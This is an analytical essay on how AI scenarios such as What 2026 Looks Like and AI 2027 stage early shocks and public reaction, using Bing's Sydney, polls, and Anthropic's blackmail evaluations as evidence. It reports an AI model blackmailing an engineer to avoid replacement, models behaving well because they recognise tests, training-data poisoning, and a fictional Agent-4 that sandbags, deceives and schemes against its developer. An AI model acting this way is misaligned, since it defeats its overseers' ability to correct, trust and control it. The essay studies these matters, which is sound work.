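# How published AI futures narratives stage early shocks and public reaction

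## How AI scenarios are written, and the parts of a staged shock

A narrative scenario is a dated story of how AI development might unfold, with enough plausible detail to follow month by month. For example, a company finishes training a model one spring, a foreign intelligence service steals it the next winter, and a crowd marches in Washington soon after. Researchers write these stories partly because discussion of advanced AI tends to be abstract, and a writer who has to give every step a date and an actor soon finds out which steps they cannot explain. Governments run foresight exercises, a related practice in which officials or experts work through possible futures in a structured study or simulation.

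Many of these stories depend on an early shock. Spies steal a model, an employee leaks a memo or a wave of layoffs arrives, and voters and governments behave differently afterwards. Scenario authors write for different purposes, and how seriously to take the shock as a forecast depends on the author's purpose.

### Best guesses, exploratory sets and simulations

A most-likely-path story follows a single path forward in time, with the author picking the likeliest next step at each point. In *What 2026 looks like* (2021), a forecast written while he was at the Center on Long-Term Risk, Daniel Kokotajlo described writing a history of 2022, taking it as given, writing a history of 2023 on top of it, and repeating. He contrasted this with most stories, whose writers start from an ending and arrange events to reach it. For *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues worked through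 shorter periods until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and did it again.

Calling a scenario a "best guess" is mostly a claim about how plausible it is compared with the alternatives. Kokotajlo wrote that he knew of no equally detailed path that was clearly more plausible, and also that he fully expected the world to diverge quickly from his. These statements are compatible because every added detail is another chance to be wrong, so even the most plausible path at a given level of detail can be very unlikely to happen as written.

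The year in the title of *AI 2027* was its writers' modal year, the single likeliest one, for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), while their medians were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, gives all earlier years together 15%, and spreads the rest thinly over the decades after. Then 2027 is the likeliest year, yet the forecaster thinks AGI will probably arrive later. Kokotajlo's own median had slipped from 2027 to 2028 before publication, according to *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), a post on the blog of the co-author Scott Alexander. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction and because changing it would have been annoying. They also regarded their forecast up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than what came after. They wrote a second, more hopeful ending by asking what would most likely lead to humans staying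 in control, so it is a best guess conditional on that outcome, which is a weaker claim than a best guess about what will happen.

Exploratory scenarios come in sets. The writers choose a few uncertainties that seem both important and hard to settle, and build one world for each combination of answers they find interesting. For example, if AI systems could improve quickly or slowly and governments could control them tightly or loosely, there are four possible worlds, and the writers produce a short history of each. They usually attach no probabilities. They claim that each world could happen and that the set covers enough of the range to be worth planning against, so the fair criticism of a set is that events fell outside all of its worlds. A shock may appear in one of the four worlds mainly to distinguish it from the others.

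In a simulation, players take the parts of companies and governments, and their decisions determine the story. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, has run one more than 30 times and describes the design on its *About Us* page. Each run takes four hours and 8 to 14 people. It starts in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. Most runs end with superintelligence, which follows human intentions in some runs but not in others. Every run includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have escalated to a world war.

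Those results depend on the players and the starting conditions the organisers set, so they can't be read as odds. If three runs in thirty ended in world war, that would not mean world war has a 10% chance of happening. Organisers can also introduce an event partway through, which practitioners call an inject, to make the players respond. They choose an inject for what it will exercise or teach, so including one doesn't mean they think the event is likely.

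These kinds of scenario sometimes mix. *AI 2027* is presented as a prediction, but it drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, so the players' instincts had some influence on its story.

### Six questions about a shock

The initiating incident in a scenario is the first event that changes how people outside the AI companies behave. A theft that a company conceals doesn't count until someone outside acts on it, even if it matters greatly to the plot. Six questions can be used to analyze such an event, and they work equally well for fiction and news.

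1. What kind of event is it? Theft, leak, accident, attack and mass layoffs are the usual candidates. Two further kinds need definitions. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing aims or using means that its developers did not intend. A loss-of-control incident is an event in which an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set and they fail to stop it in time.
2. What harm does it do? The answer can be deaths, money, distress or nothing at all.
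3. Who finds out first?
4. How, and how soon, does the public learn? The disclosure route is the way the news gets out: through a victim, the company, a leak, a journalist, a government, or harm that anyone can see.
5. How large is the reaction, and on what measure? A reaction measure is the quantity used to express it, such as a poll share, the size of a protest or a new law.
6. What does the reaction change?

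The third and fourth questions are separate because, although victims and the public learn together in a simple accident, they often learn at different times. The first to know may also be someone other than the company that runs the AI system. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) includes the case of the Pravda network, more than 280 websites with links to Russian military intelligence that planted Kremlin-aligned disinformation where AI developers would collect it as training data. An audit found that ten major chatbots repeated the network's narratives at a rate of 33%. Intelligence analysts, investigative journalists and media auditors pieced together the operation, which the developers' own monitoring data had not revealed.

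### A historical example: Bing's "Sydney", February 2023

Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine on February 7, 2023. The episode that followed is now over, and it is small enough to break into its parts quickly.

The event was a mild case of misalignment. In long conversations the chatbot called itself Sydney, an old internal codename, and became hostile or amorous. It told Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, that it loved him and that he was not happily married. The *South China Morning Post* reported that month that the chatbot had also compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler. Microsoft said very long sessions could confuse the model and produce a tone the company "did not intend". Microsoft could restrict the system whenever it chose, and did so within days, so this was not a loss-of-control incident. The harm from these exchanges was limited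 to upsetting some users, including Roose, who wrote that the conversation had left him deeply unsettled.

The earliest known complaint came from a user in India named Deepa Gupta, who posted on Microsoft's support forum on November 23, 2022, that a chatbot called Sydney had told him he was "irrelevant and doomed". Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not confirm that the replies Gupta posted were authentic, though they closely resemble those Roose and others received later. Microsoft confirmed that it had been testing a Sydney chatbot in India since late 2020.

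Almost nobody read Gupta's forum post at first, and the public learned of the problem from journalists. Prakash (2023) was describing press accounts of an angry, moody Bing when the chatbot was just over a week old. Disclosure looks very quick if counted from the chatbot's launch, but it took about twelve weeks from Gupta's post. The post came to wider notice only when Ben Schmidt, a data designer, pointed it out after the *New York Times* had put Roose's conversation with the chatbot on its front page. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That may be so, but Gupta's post suggests that a small public test had already revealed them.

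The press reacted loudly, but front pages reflect editors' judgement and can't be used to work out what share of the population was worried. Some specialists called for regulation, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell cited Roose's conversation when he testified to the US Senate that July.

Microsoft responded immediately by restricting the chatbot. On February 17 it limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 turns a day, and made the chatbot end the conversation when users asked about its feelings. Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions* reports that five days later the company raised the limits to six and 60 and promised 100 turns a day soon.

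A warning shot is an incident with limited harm that people widely take as evidence of a larger danger to come. This definition is awkward because it depends on how many people react that way. Kokotajlo (2020), in *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, also defined the term by its effect on people, as an event that makes a substantial fraction of governments, AI researchers and other relevant actors much more worried about existential risk from AI. By "substantial" he meant more than half of those who had been sceptical or dismissive. A commenter replied that this was a high bar, which COVID-19 would probably fail as a warning about pandemics. Kokotajlo agreed that a run of minor events that slowly won over most sceptics would be just as good and much more likely.

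*What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* (2024), an essay on the website of the pseudonymous writer Gwern, uses Sydney to argue against the idea of a warning shot. It calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition nothing terrible happened, so one observer sees a narrow escape and another sees a patched bug. Early failures by weak systems will also tend to look incompetent, even endearing, as Sydney's threats did to the people who set them to music. A promise to take a danger seriously once there is a warning shot therefore commits a person to very little.

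The objection is a good one, and it is a reason to ask about the event and the reaction separately. An observer can establish what Sydney did, who was hurt and who knew first without deciding whether it was a warning. Only the last two questions help decide that. In Sydney's case, some specialists took it as a warning and Microsoft adjusted some settings, but there is little sign that most people concluded anything about larger dangers.

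### Measuring what the public thinks

Polls give scenario authors their most exact-looking reaction measures, and two kinds need explaining.

Net approval is the percentage of people who approve minus the percentage who disapprove. If 40% approve of an AI company and 50% disapprove, its net approval is −10. It is also −10 if 5% approve, 15% disapprove and everyone else has no opinion, so a divided public and an indifferent one can produce the same figure. Net approval drops two points for every 1% of the public that switches from approval to disapproval.

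Answers to the most-important-problem question are much harder to shift. The polling company Gallup asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" without offering a list of answers. Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 adults by telephone between July 1 and 19, with a margin of error of four percentage points. Some people named more than one problem, so the answers added up to 133%, or still only about four answers for every three people.

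Problems compete on the most-important-problem question because each person gives only a few answers. Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, which records the results over time, shows that 39% of Americans named an economic problem in early September 2001 and 20% did in October, after the attacks of September 11. People's attention had shifted, though the economy had not recovered. Problems don't compete in this way when a question asks about worry. The interviewer names the subject, and a person can say yes to AI and also to inflation, crime and war. To register on the most-important-problem question, the same person has to think of AI unprompted and put it ahead of nearly everything else.

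Worry about AI could rise sharply without showing up when people are asked to name the country's most important problem. In September 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that 27% of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. That month, 1% of adults named "advancement of computers/technology" as the country's most important problem. Gallup has no separate category for AI. Some people who fear losing work to AI may have been counted under unemployment and jobs instead, but that category was also at 1%. The two polls differ in subject as well as form, since one asked workers about their own jobs and the other asked all adults about the whole country. Small changes at this level mean nothing, because 1% of the sample is about a dozen people.

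Answers to the question can still change quickly. Gallup's *Government Still Leads as Nation's Top Problem* put mentions of immigration at 10% in January 2026 and 20% in February, after immigration agents killed two US citizens. Gallup thought attention to the killings had probably contributed. But 19% had named immigration in December, so much of the rise was a return to its earlier level. The 20% also combined opposite complaints, with Republicans mostly concerned about illegal immigration and border security and Democrats criticising the government's enforcement. In *AI 2027*, 20% of Americans name AI as the top problem in October 2027. That would bring a subject hardly anyone named in 2026 up to immigration's February 2026 level, and the figure alone would not show what those people wanted done about AI.

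## What 2026 Looks Like: alarming evidence that alarms few people

Kokotajlo's earlier story, *What 2026 looks like*, has no comparable surge in public concern. He posted it on the forum LessWrong on August 6, 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. In the story, researchers find AI systems that will press a button to kill everyone, and almost nobody changes their mind. Kokotajlo explained why, and a 2025 experiment resembles the one he imagined closely enough to test his explanation.

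### The story from 2024 to 2026

In *What 2026 looks like*, there are no obvious warning shots in 2024 because the AIs are too clumsy to deceive anyone cleverly. They make silly mistakes, and when they pursue an aim their developers did not intend, they do it so plainly that the developers notice and fix it. In Kokotajlo's example, a company rewards its chatbot for long conversations, the chatbot starts stalling, and the company sheepishly adjusts the reward.

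Propaganda is the bigger problem that year. Websites had long compared two versions of a headline to see which drew more clicks. Now language models write many versions of whole articles, and some models use polling to learn which versions push readers towards a chosen opinion. Political campaigns do a lot of this before a US election that Kamala Harris wins. Russia uses language models to produce fake posts cheaply, and Western platforms train their newsfeeds and chatbots to nudge users towards approved views. The Chinese government goes further than either.

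A growing bipartisan movement opposes these trends, but its members disagree about whether the main threat is censorship or Russian interference. Stricter moderation would block more foreign propaganda but give platforms more power over what people can say. Russia works to widen the split, though Kokotajlo thought American polarisation would have produced much the same result without any help.

In 2025, safety researchers begin asking AIs whether they are aligned and whether larger versions of them would kill people. The researchers also build honeypots, contrived situations in which an AI seems able to gain from treachery. Some AIs press "kill all humans" buttons, lie about how dangerous a proposed AI design is, or announce that they are not aligned. The press runs excitable stories, but few people are shocked. People have also grown used to AIs that play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation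 and betrayal, and often lie when asked whether they plan to betray a player. Nobody minds, because the developers trained these AIs on a game that rewards lying.

By 2026 in the story, various countries have passed laws against AI propaganda, but the laws have large gaps. One might cover Facebook and exempt the *New York Times*, and another might cover advertisers and exempt political campaigns. Enforcement is often poor. Most people now spend their time online in one of four territories, run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin, each with its own censorship and propaganda. Many Western governments are gridlocked because their politicians have absorbed the same propaganda as everyone else, which weakens the response to it.

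The 2026 chapter ends with what Kokotajlo called chatbot class consciousness. Users ask chatbots about their feelings and desires millions of times a day. The early answers are inconsistent, which embarrasses the companies, so they train the chatbots to stick to one account. Flat denials bore people, and in the Western left's territory, at least, chatbots end up describing what pains and pleases them and complaining that the system is rigged. Some companies try to forbid this, but users get round the ban with euphemisms, such as "anticipation of negative reward" for pain. Nobody knows whether the chatbots mean any of it, or at least anyone who does know can't convince the others. Chatbots' claims about themselves are poor evidence here because training rewarded them, and lying at Diplomacy is poor evidence for the same reason.

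Strictly speaking, the story has no initiating incident. Researchers discover the button-pressing and journalists report it, but it harms no one and changes nothing outside the field. Kokotajlo gives no measure of how people react to it. Propaganda does change how people outside the AI companies behave, but it builds up over years, and no single event starts the movement.

Kokotajlo did not intend the public's calm to reassure his readers. In a note he added after ChatGPT's release, he disclosed that his unfinished draft for 2027 includes an AI takeover. He also thought many readers who found the published years reasonable had missed how strongly such events in real life would suggest that something drastic was close.

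### Why the evidence cancels out

"What 2026 Looks Like" traces the muted reaction to the way researchers test for betrayal. They can't wait for an AI to betray someone when the stakes are real, so they build a situation in which betrayal looks attractive. The AI's behaviour depends heavily on the details of that situation, so a researcher who tries enough variations can get almost any result, including the opposite one. A worried person cites a test in which the AI betrayed someone, and a sceptic cites one in which it refused. Each can say that the other's result came from how the test was set up, so neither has a reason to change their mind.

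Some arithmetic shows when this is right. Suppose researchers try 200 independent set-ups on a model and publish any in which it does something terrible. If a fairly harmless model has a 2% chance of misbehaving in each set-up, the chance of at least one alarming result is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. For a dangerous model with a 20% chance each time, it is practically 100%. These chances are so close that a reader learns almost nothing from an alarming headline about which model the researchers had.

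But a reader who learns how long the search took is much better informed, because on average the harmless model would first misbehave at about the fiftieth set-up and the dangerous one at about the fifth. So contrived results cancel out only when people hear that a behaviour happened but not how hard it was to produce.

An AI's refusal in one set-up also offsets a button press in another only for some questions. The refusal matters to someone asking what the AI is "really" like, but not to someone deciding whether to give it access to company email, because an AI that fails in one set-up is a security risk even if it refuses in a hundred others.

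Kokotajlo had built a check on such results into the story. In the same passage as the button, some researchers get an AI to explain that Islam is true. He told the magazine *Asterisk* in 2026 that this was his control group. If people can get an AI to say that, they can get it to say nearly anything, and the button may not mean much. He had briefly tried it on ChatGPT and mostly succeeded, after a lot of coaxing. The control would be poor if the account left out the coaxing, because the effort shows how far the model was from saying it unprompted.

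### Kokotajlo's review in 2026

In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo for *Asterisk* and went through the story year by year. Kokotajlo said he had "basically missed" on propaganda. He thought it had happened, but less than he had feared.

He was less certain why. He had usually said that governments, companies and political campaigns were slower to use the technology for bad purposes than he expected, but he told Collier that this might not be true. Another explanation was that he had extended a trend from 2021, when many technology companies seemed to him to be openly left-wing and using moderation to influence debate. He expected them to automate this and their opponents to build separate platforms. Instead, the companies largely stopped, some of them came to support Donald Trump, and Elon Musk bought Twitter. Musk's purchase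 changed who ran a major platform, but it didn't require any advance in AI, and many left-wing users stayed.

Collier suggested that core political beliefs are hard to shift and that developers have struggled to give models a partisan slant. Kokotajlo replied that a competent effort would use a tilt too slight for outsiders to notice. He doubted that companies were doing this, partly because no whistleblower had come forward and partly because a company would need some way to measure whether it had changed a user's mind. But he wouldn't rule out that AI propaganda was as large as he had predicted and nobody had realised. This makes the prediction harder to score than "basically missed" suggests, because apparent calm would do little to disprove hidden influence.

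The prediction about treachery tests held up better. Collier raised it herself, saying that researchers setting up chances for AIs to profit from treachery, and people then arguing over confusing results, had "certainly happened a lot in 2025". Kokotajlo agreed and then explained the control.

Kokotajlo rated the passage on chatbots' views of themselves partly right and partly wrong. Companies did begin with stock denials that their models had feelings, and several later moved away from them. He had expected competition for users to drive the change, but Collier thought the personalities of Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok came more from their developers' convictions. Kokotajlo conceded that he had probably put too much weight on the market.

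The author gave these grades to his own work in a friendly interview. *Evaluating what 2026 looks like so far* (2025), an outside reader's assessment of the chapters for 2022 to 2024, rates 19 of 35 predictions completely correct. The reader spent about an hour on the work and relied mostly on intuition. That reader also had the impression that the technical claims held up better than the social ones, and most of the shocks and reactions are social claims.

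### The blackmail test of 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with a system card, a long document on the model's testing. One test closely resembles Kokotajlo's honeypots. The researchers told the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. It could learn from them that the company would soon replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an extramarital affair. The researchers also instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

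The model often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer dropped the replacement. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said the new system was more capable and shared the model's values, and more often when they implied that it did not. Earlier models had also used blackmail in a noticeable fraction of runs.

The same document contained much of the case for staying calm. The researchers had deliberately limited the model to two options, blackmail or accepting replacement. When it had more options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. Anthropic found no coherent hidden goals and did not think its concerns about the model's behaviour amounted to a major new risk. Kokotajlo had imagined opposing camps producing opposite results, but here Anthropic published both the alarming and the reassuring evidence.

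The press coverage was about as he had pictured. Axios' headline, *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), left out the fictional setting, though the article described it. Fortune (2025) called the test "fictional and highly contrived" but still took it as evidence that the model was capable of unethical strategic reasoning. PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* asked whether the story had to be clickbait and answered no. Improve the News' *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 Found to Blackmail Developers in Tests* printed two ready-made interpretations, one that the results should give everyone pause and the other that such behaviour would not occur in normal use.

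Anthropic ran similar scenarios on models from many developers later that year, and the dispute continued into 2026. David Sacks, co-chair of the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, attacked the research in Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*. He said the researchers had reworked the prompt more than 200 times to get a headline, that blackmail was "really the only logical result" of the set-up, and that a year later nobody had seen this behaviour "in the wild".

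The first point repeats the argument from the arithmetic above and has some force. A result that took 200 attempts to find is weaker evidence about a model's ordinary conduct than one found on the third attempt. But the number of attempts doesn't explain why the model chose blackmail 84% of the time once the researchers had settled on a scenario. The second point is wrong as stated, because the model could have accepted being replaced. Blackmail is logically required only if the model puts its own survival or goals ahead of the engineer, and the test measured whether it would. The third point is about how often the behaviour occurs in real use, and only real incidents can show that.

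*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* defends such work on more limited grounds. It argues that these tests are meant to establish that a behaviour exists and which framings bring it out, and that they provide little evidence of what a model usually does. It also proposes measuring how long people take to elicit a behaviour, a figure the cancelling argument depends on leaving out.

Anthropic's later work supports the claim that small details matter. According to IFLScience's *Anthropic thinks their chatbot chooses evil*, the model was somewhat more likely to attempt blackmail when the scenario gave it a made-up name such as Alex. The researchers hypothesised that the name led it to behave like a character in a dramatic story and set its safety training aside. Sceptics can cite this as evidence that the model was only playing a part, but a model with access to real email could play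 the same part and send the threat to a real engineer.

### When the good results are suspect too

Within months, reassuring results could be dismissed in the same way. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reported that Anthropic's next major model recognised many alignment tests as tests and then behaved "unusually well". In October 2025 Willison (2025) quoted a passage from the system card for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In it, Anthropic declined to publish full results for its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios because the model had often remarked that it was being tested, and the company did not trust that it would behave the same way in a real emergency.

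This goes further than Kokotajlo's argument. In his story, people need two different set-ups to get two opposite results. Here one set-up is enough, because critics can attribute a bad result to the test being contrived and a good result to the model noticing that it was.

Training also made good results harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) reported that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had resorted to blackmail in this evaluation, whereas Opus 4 had done so in up to 96% of runs. But training a model on situations very like the test could lower its blackmail rate without improving its behaviour on a separate assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a rate near zero partly through such training, and it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models did.

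The company's experiments also suggest a way out of the stalemate. Researchers trained one model on examples of an AI resisting temptations similar to those in the tests, but its average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When they rewrote the examples so that the AI also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which a human faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice, produced the same improvement. Those conversations looked little like the tests, so the model is unlikely to have passed by memorising the right responses, and it also did better on the separate assessment. This result is harder to dismiss than a perfect score on a test the model has practised for, although it could still be misleading if the model recognises when it is being tested.

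### Who the test moved

Anthropic, at least, reacted by changing how it trained later models. The company wrote that after the Claude 4 models it was clear that its safety training needed to improve. In Kokotajlo's story, by contrast, the 2025 findings are confusing and not very useful to researchers.

The researchers also wanted to reach people outside the field. A member of Anthropic's alignment team, in remarks that Willison (2026) reproduced, said the point was to have "something to describe to policymakers", with results "visceral enough to land with people". They partly succeeded. The study reached business television, where Betsy Atkins, who chairs an advisory board at Google Cloud, described its results with alarm, and Sacks, a presidential adviser, felt the need to rebut them. But a demonstration designed to be vivid is also easier to dismiss as a stunt, as Sacks did.

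It is much harder to say whether the wider public noticed. YouGov found that the share of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race rose after March 2025, but such a general question can't show what caused the rise. Two Reuters/Ipsos polls put worry about the increased use of AI at 68% in 2023 and 73% in June 2026, according to The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). Most people were therefore worried well before the blackmail test, so a laboratory result that fitted their fears may not have seemed like news. Others probably never heard of the test. Kokotajlo's argument applies best to people who followed the dispute closely enough to have an answer ready for the other side's evidence.

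## AI 2027: dangers kept secret until a leak

*AI 2027* describes similarly ambiguous evidence that an AI is treacherous, but this time there is an uproar. Congress issues subpoenas, European leaders demand a pause, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. In the 2021 story, people hear about worrying results soon after researchers produce them, whereas in *AI 2027* a company and a few dozen officials keep the results secret, along with much else that happens in 2027, until someone leaks a memo.

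OpenBrain, the fictional American AI developer in AI 2027, is three to nine months ahead of its rivals and names its models Agent-0, Agent-1 and so on. Its main Chinese competitor is DeepCent.

### Job fears in 2026

The public sees little misbehaviour by AI in the early chapters. By late 2025, incidents in ordinary use are less extreme than those of 2023 and 2024, such as Bing's Sydney and Google's Gemini telling a user to die. This claim covers only replies that users did nothing to encourage, and AI 2027 expects that people who try can still get an AI to say all sorts of things. Agent-1 flatters OpenBrain's researchers and, in a few rigged demonstrations, hides evidence that it failed at a task, but customers meet nothing like Sydney. The claim about ordinary use concerns 2025, so it can already be tested against real incidents.

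OpenBrain also keeps its best models internal for longer, so from early 2026 it has better models than the public realizes. Kevin Roose learned what Sydney was like by talking to it, but no journalist can talk to a model that OpenBrain uses only internally. Safety researchers had warned for years that a company could use AI to speed up its own AI research out of public view. In a footnote to *AI 2027*, OpenBrain instead cites the danger of such models as a reason not to tell the public about them.

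Changes in the job market are harder to hide. In late 2026 OpenBrain releases a model ten times cheaper than Agent-1. The stock market has risen 30% that year, but the job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil. Many people fear that the next models will take their jobs, and 10,000 protest in Washington. No single incident sets off the protest, and AI 2027 describes no change in policy after it. Around the same time, the Department of Defense starts hiring OpenBrain for cyber work and data analysis, under a contract that the company announces but doesn't emphasise.

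### The theft of Agent-2

In January 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2, if it escaped, might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection, though nobody knows whether it would. OpenBrain keeps the model in-house. AI 2027 gives the number of people who know its full capabilities as 200 at OpenBrain, of whom 140 work on making models more capable and 10 on alignment, and 50 government officials. Chinese spies inside the company also know, so Beijing finds out before America's allies do.

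China steals the model in February. Its agents use an insider's credentials to copy the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in pieces from about 25 servers, finishing in under two hours. An AI that monitors network traffic flags the transfer to company leaders, who tell the White House. The President adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, but these do little immediate damage. The United States and China both reposition forces around Taiwan.

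The theft is the scenario's initiating incident because the government acts differently afterwards, but nothing in the story suggests that voters ever hear of it. Voters change their behaviour eight months later, in response to an event with a different cause.

The AI Futures Project was also more confident about the theft than about what follows. It describes April 2027 as the last point in the story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". It thought AI companies were unlikely to become secure enough to stop China in the near future, and that governments would consider extreme moves after April. The leak, the backlash and both endings come later.

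### Keeping the secret

Secrecy tightens in the spring. OpenBrain has promised to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deploying them, but it defines deployment as release outside the company, so the British government learns nothing. The US government requires security clearances for everyone who works on the models. OpenBrain sidelines or fires some foreigners and people with suspect political views. It does the same to some people sympathetic to AI safety, because they might become whistleblowers. By August the authorities are wiretapping employees.

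How long 250 people could keep such a secret depends on how likely each of them is to go to the press, which nobody knows. If each has a 1% chance per year, independently of the others, the chance that all of them stay quiet from January to September is about 15%. If each has a 0.1% chance per year, it is about 83%. Firing likely whistleblowers should lower the risk from those who remain, but the people fired still know the secret and now have a grievance.

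In *AI 2027*, the word "superintelligence" has entered public discussion by May, but academics, politicians and journalists still underestimate how fast AI is improving. This is partly because they lack access to OpenBrain's newest models and partly because the truth sounds like science fiction.

### Approval falls slowly

In July, other American companies release models approaching OpenBrain's January level and push for regulation to slow OpenBrain down. OpenBrain responds by announcing that it has achieved AGI and releasing Agent-3-mini, a cheap model that is better than the typical OpenBrain employee. Programmers can hardly find new jobs, and the public sees AI as a Big Tech plot to steal its jobs. OpenBrain's net approval is −35 (25% approve, 60% disapprove and 15% are unsure), and in August it is falling towards −40.

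*AI 2027* did not have to assume much of a change in public opinion to reach these ratings, because most of the hostility already existed. Its April 2025 blog reply to critics put OpenAI's real net approval rating at −24 and predicted that it would get worse as people lost their jobs. A fall from −24 to −35 requires only 5.5% of the public to switch from approval to disapproval, and another 2.5% would take it to −40. So about one American in twelve turns against the leading developer during more than two years of rapid progress, which end with a company announcing AGI.

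Agent-3-mini could have caused a bigger shock. A week before its release, OpenBrain gives it to outside evaluators, and one of them retrains it on public data about biological weapons. The retrained model gives amateurs instructions that look frighteningly effective. The government believes that terrorists who obtained the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. But the model is hard to misuse while it runs on OpenBrain's servers, so there is no attack for the public to react to. Meanwhile, 10% of Americans, mostly young, consider an AI a close friend.

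The White House knows how unpopular AI is. It offers job training and unemployment insurance, points to the booming stock market, and then focuses on beating China. A small group of officials plans for an AI escaping human control, though they think this is unlikely.

### A misaligned model that stays put

Agent-4, which OpenBrain finishes in September, is better at AI research than any human, but it is misaligned. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks and could check honesty only in a narrow range of cases, so the model treats honesty as an annoying constraint. It plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to Agent-4 instead of to OpenBrain's rules.

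Agent-4 chooses not to try to escape from its data centre. OpenBrain already trusts it with more and more work, including the design of Agent-5, and it would lose that trust if anyone noticed an escape. *AI 2027* treats this choice as uncertain and lists reasons a misaligned AI might escape anyway: it might find its successor too hard to align, a company in a race might punish it only lightly, and copies outside the data centre could act quickly without human approval.

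The choice also determines how the public could learn of the problem. An escaping AI might break into other organisations' computers, and those organisations could report it. Sabotage inside a data centre has no outside victim to report it, so the public learns of it only if OpenBrain or the government discloses it or an insider leaks it.

OpenBrain has two kinds of evidence that its new model, Agent-4, may be misaligned. Agent-3, which helps to test it, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment tasks. Noise should make performance worse, so a likely explanation is that Agent-4 was failing on purpose and the noise interfered with its effort to do so. Probes, which recognise certain patterns in a model's internal activity, also often indicate that Agent-4 is thinking about deception and AI takeover when its work gives it no reason to.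 But the probes raise false alarms, and each oddity could have an innocent explanation. The alignment researchers circulate a memo about their concerns. The safety team asks to suspend Agent-4 until it knows more, but OpenBrain's leaders hesitate because DeepCent is only two months behind.

AI 2027 calls it "very plausible" that nobody would catch an AI scheming like this. The backlash therefore depends on two uncertain steps. Researchers inside the company must discover the scheming, and then their memo about it must leak to a newspaper.

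### The leak of October 2027

A whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*, which runs it under the headline "Secret OpenBrain AI is Out of Control, Insider Warns". The public learns of Agent-4 for the first time. The headline overstates the evidence. Agent-4 has been breaking OpenBrain's rules, but this is not yet a loss-of-control incident because nobody has tried to stop it and failed.

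Besides the suspicions in the memo, the article cites tests of Agent-4's ability to help make biological weapons, persuade people and automate most white-collar jobs. If OpenBrain had published these findings over the year, readers might have absorbed and debated them one at a time. Instead they learn them all in one morning, and discover that the company and the government had been hiding them. In 2028 voters are still angry that the government seemed to be keeping things from them.

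The backlash is massive, and Chinese and Russian propaganda bots make it worse. Congress subpoenas administration officials, OpenBrain executives and members of the alignment team. Many legislators, especially in the opposition party, call stopping AI their top priority. America's allies realise that Washington had been placating them with glimpses of obsolete models. European leaders accuse the United States of "creating rogue AGI" and hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join in.

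*AI 2027* leaves unclear how many people take the memo as a warning shot. Legislators give job loss, misalignment and dangerous capabilities as reasons to stop AI, and the 20% who name AI as the top problem could have any of these in mind. AI now does a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024. Unemployment has risen by only one percentage point in a year, but workers who fear losing their jobs next could be angry about AI without having any view of Agent-4's motives.

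This may also explain why the public in *AI 2027* reacts so differently from the unimpressed public in *What 2026 looks like*. Probes that raise false alarms are no more conclusive than an AI pressing a button in a contrived test, and a sceptic could dismiss both. But people who doubt that the AI is misaligned can still resent losing work to it, or learning that the government misled them. Agent-4 also runs much of OpenBrain's daily business and its cybersecurity, so the suspicions are about a system that already has power. *AI 2027* doesn't discuss the contrast.

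### Ten votes

The White House responds by expanding its contract with OpenBrain to set up an Oversight Committee, where several government employees sit with the company's leaders. Officials consider replacing the chief executive but drop the idea when staff protest. The government tells the public that OpenBrain had been out of control and that it has now established oversight.

The committee takes over the decision that people outside are fighting about. Worried researchers ask it to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would sacrifice America's lead. The chief executive proposes more safety training and closer monitoring, which would let OpenBrain continue at nearly full speed. Members of Congress can subpoena people and allies can hold summits, but neither group has a vote on the decision. AI 2027 expects little from Congress,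 which an earlier footnote describes as too slow, divided, deferential to the President and badly informed.

After the leak and the outcry, the story splits into two endings. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and humanity goes extinct. In the slowdown ending, two members vote the other way, so the committee decides 6–4 to slow down, and humanity survives. AI 2027 attributes the decision to slow down to "immense public pressure" and the committee's own fears, which suggests that a backlash makes a slowdown possible but doesn't guarantee one. Its authors found the race ending more plausible.

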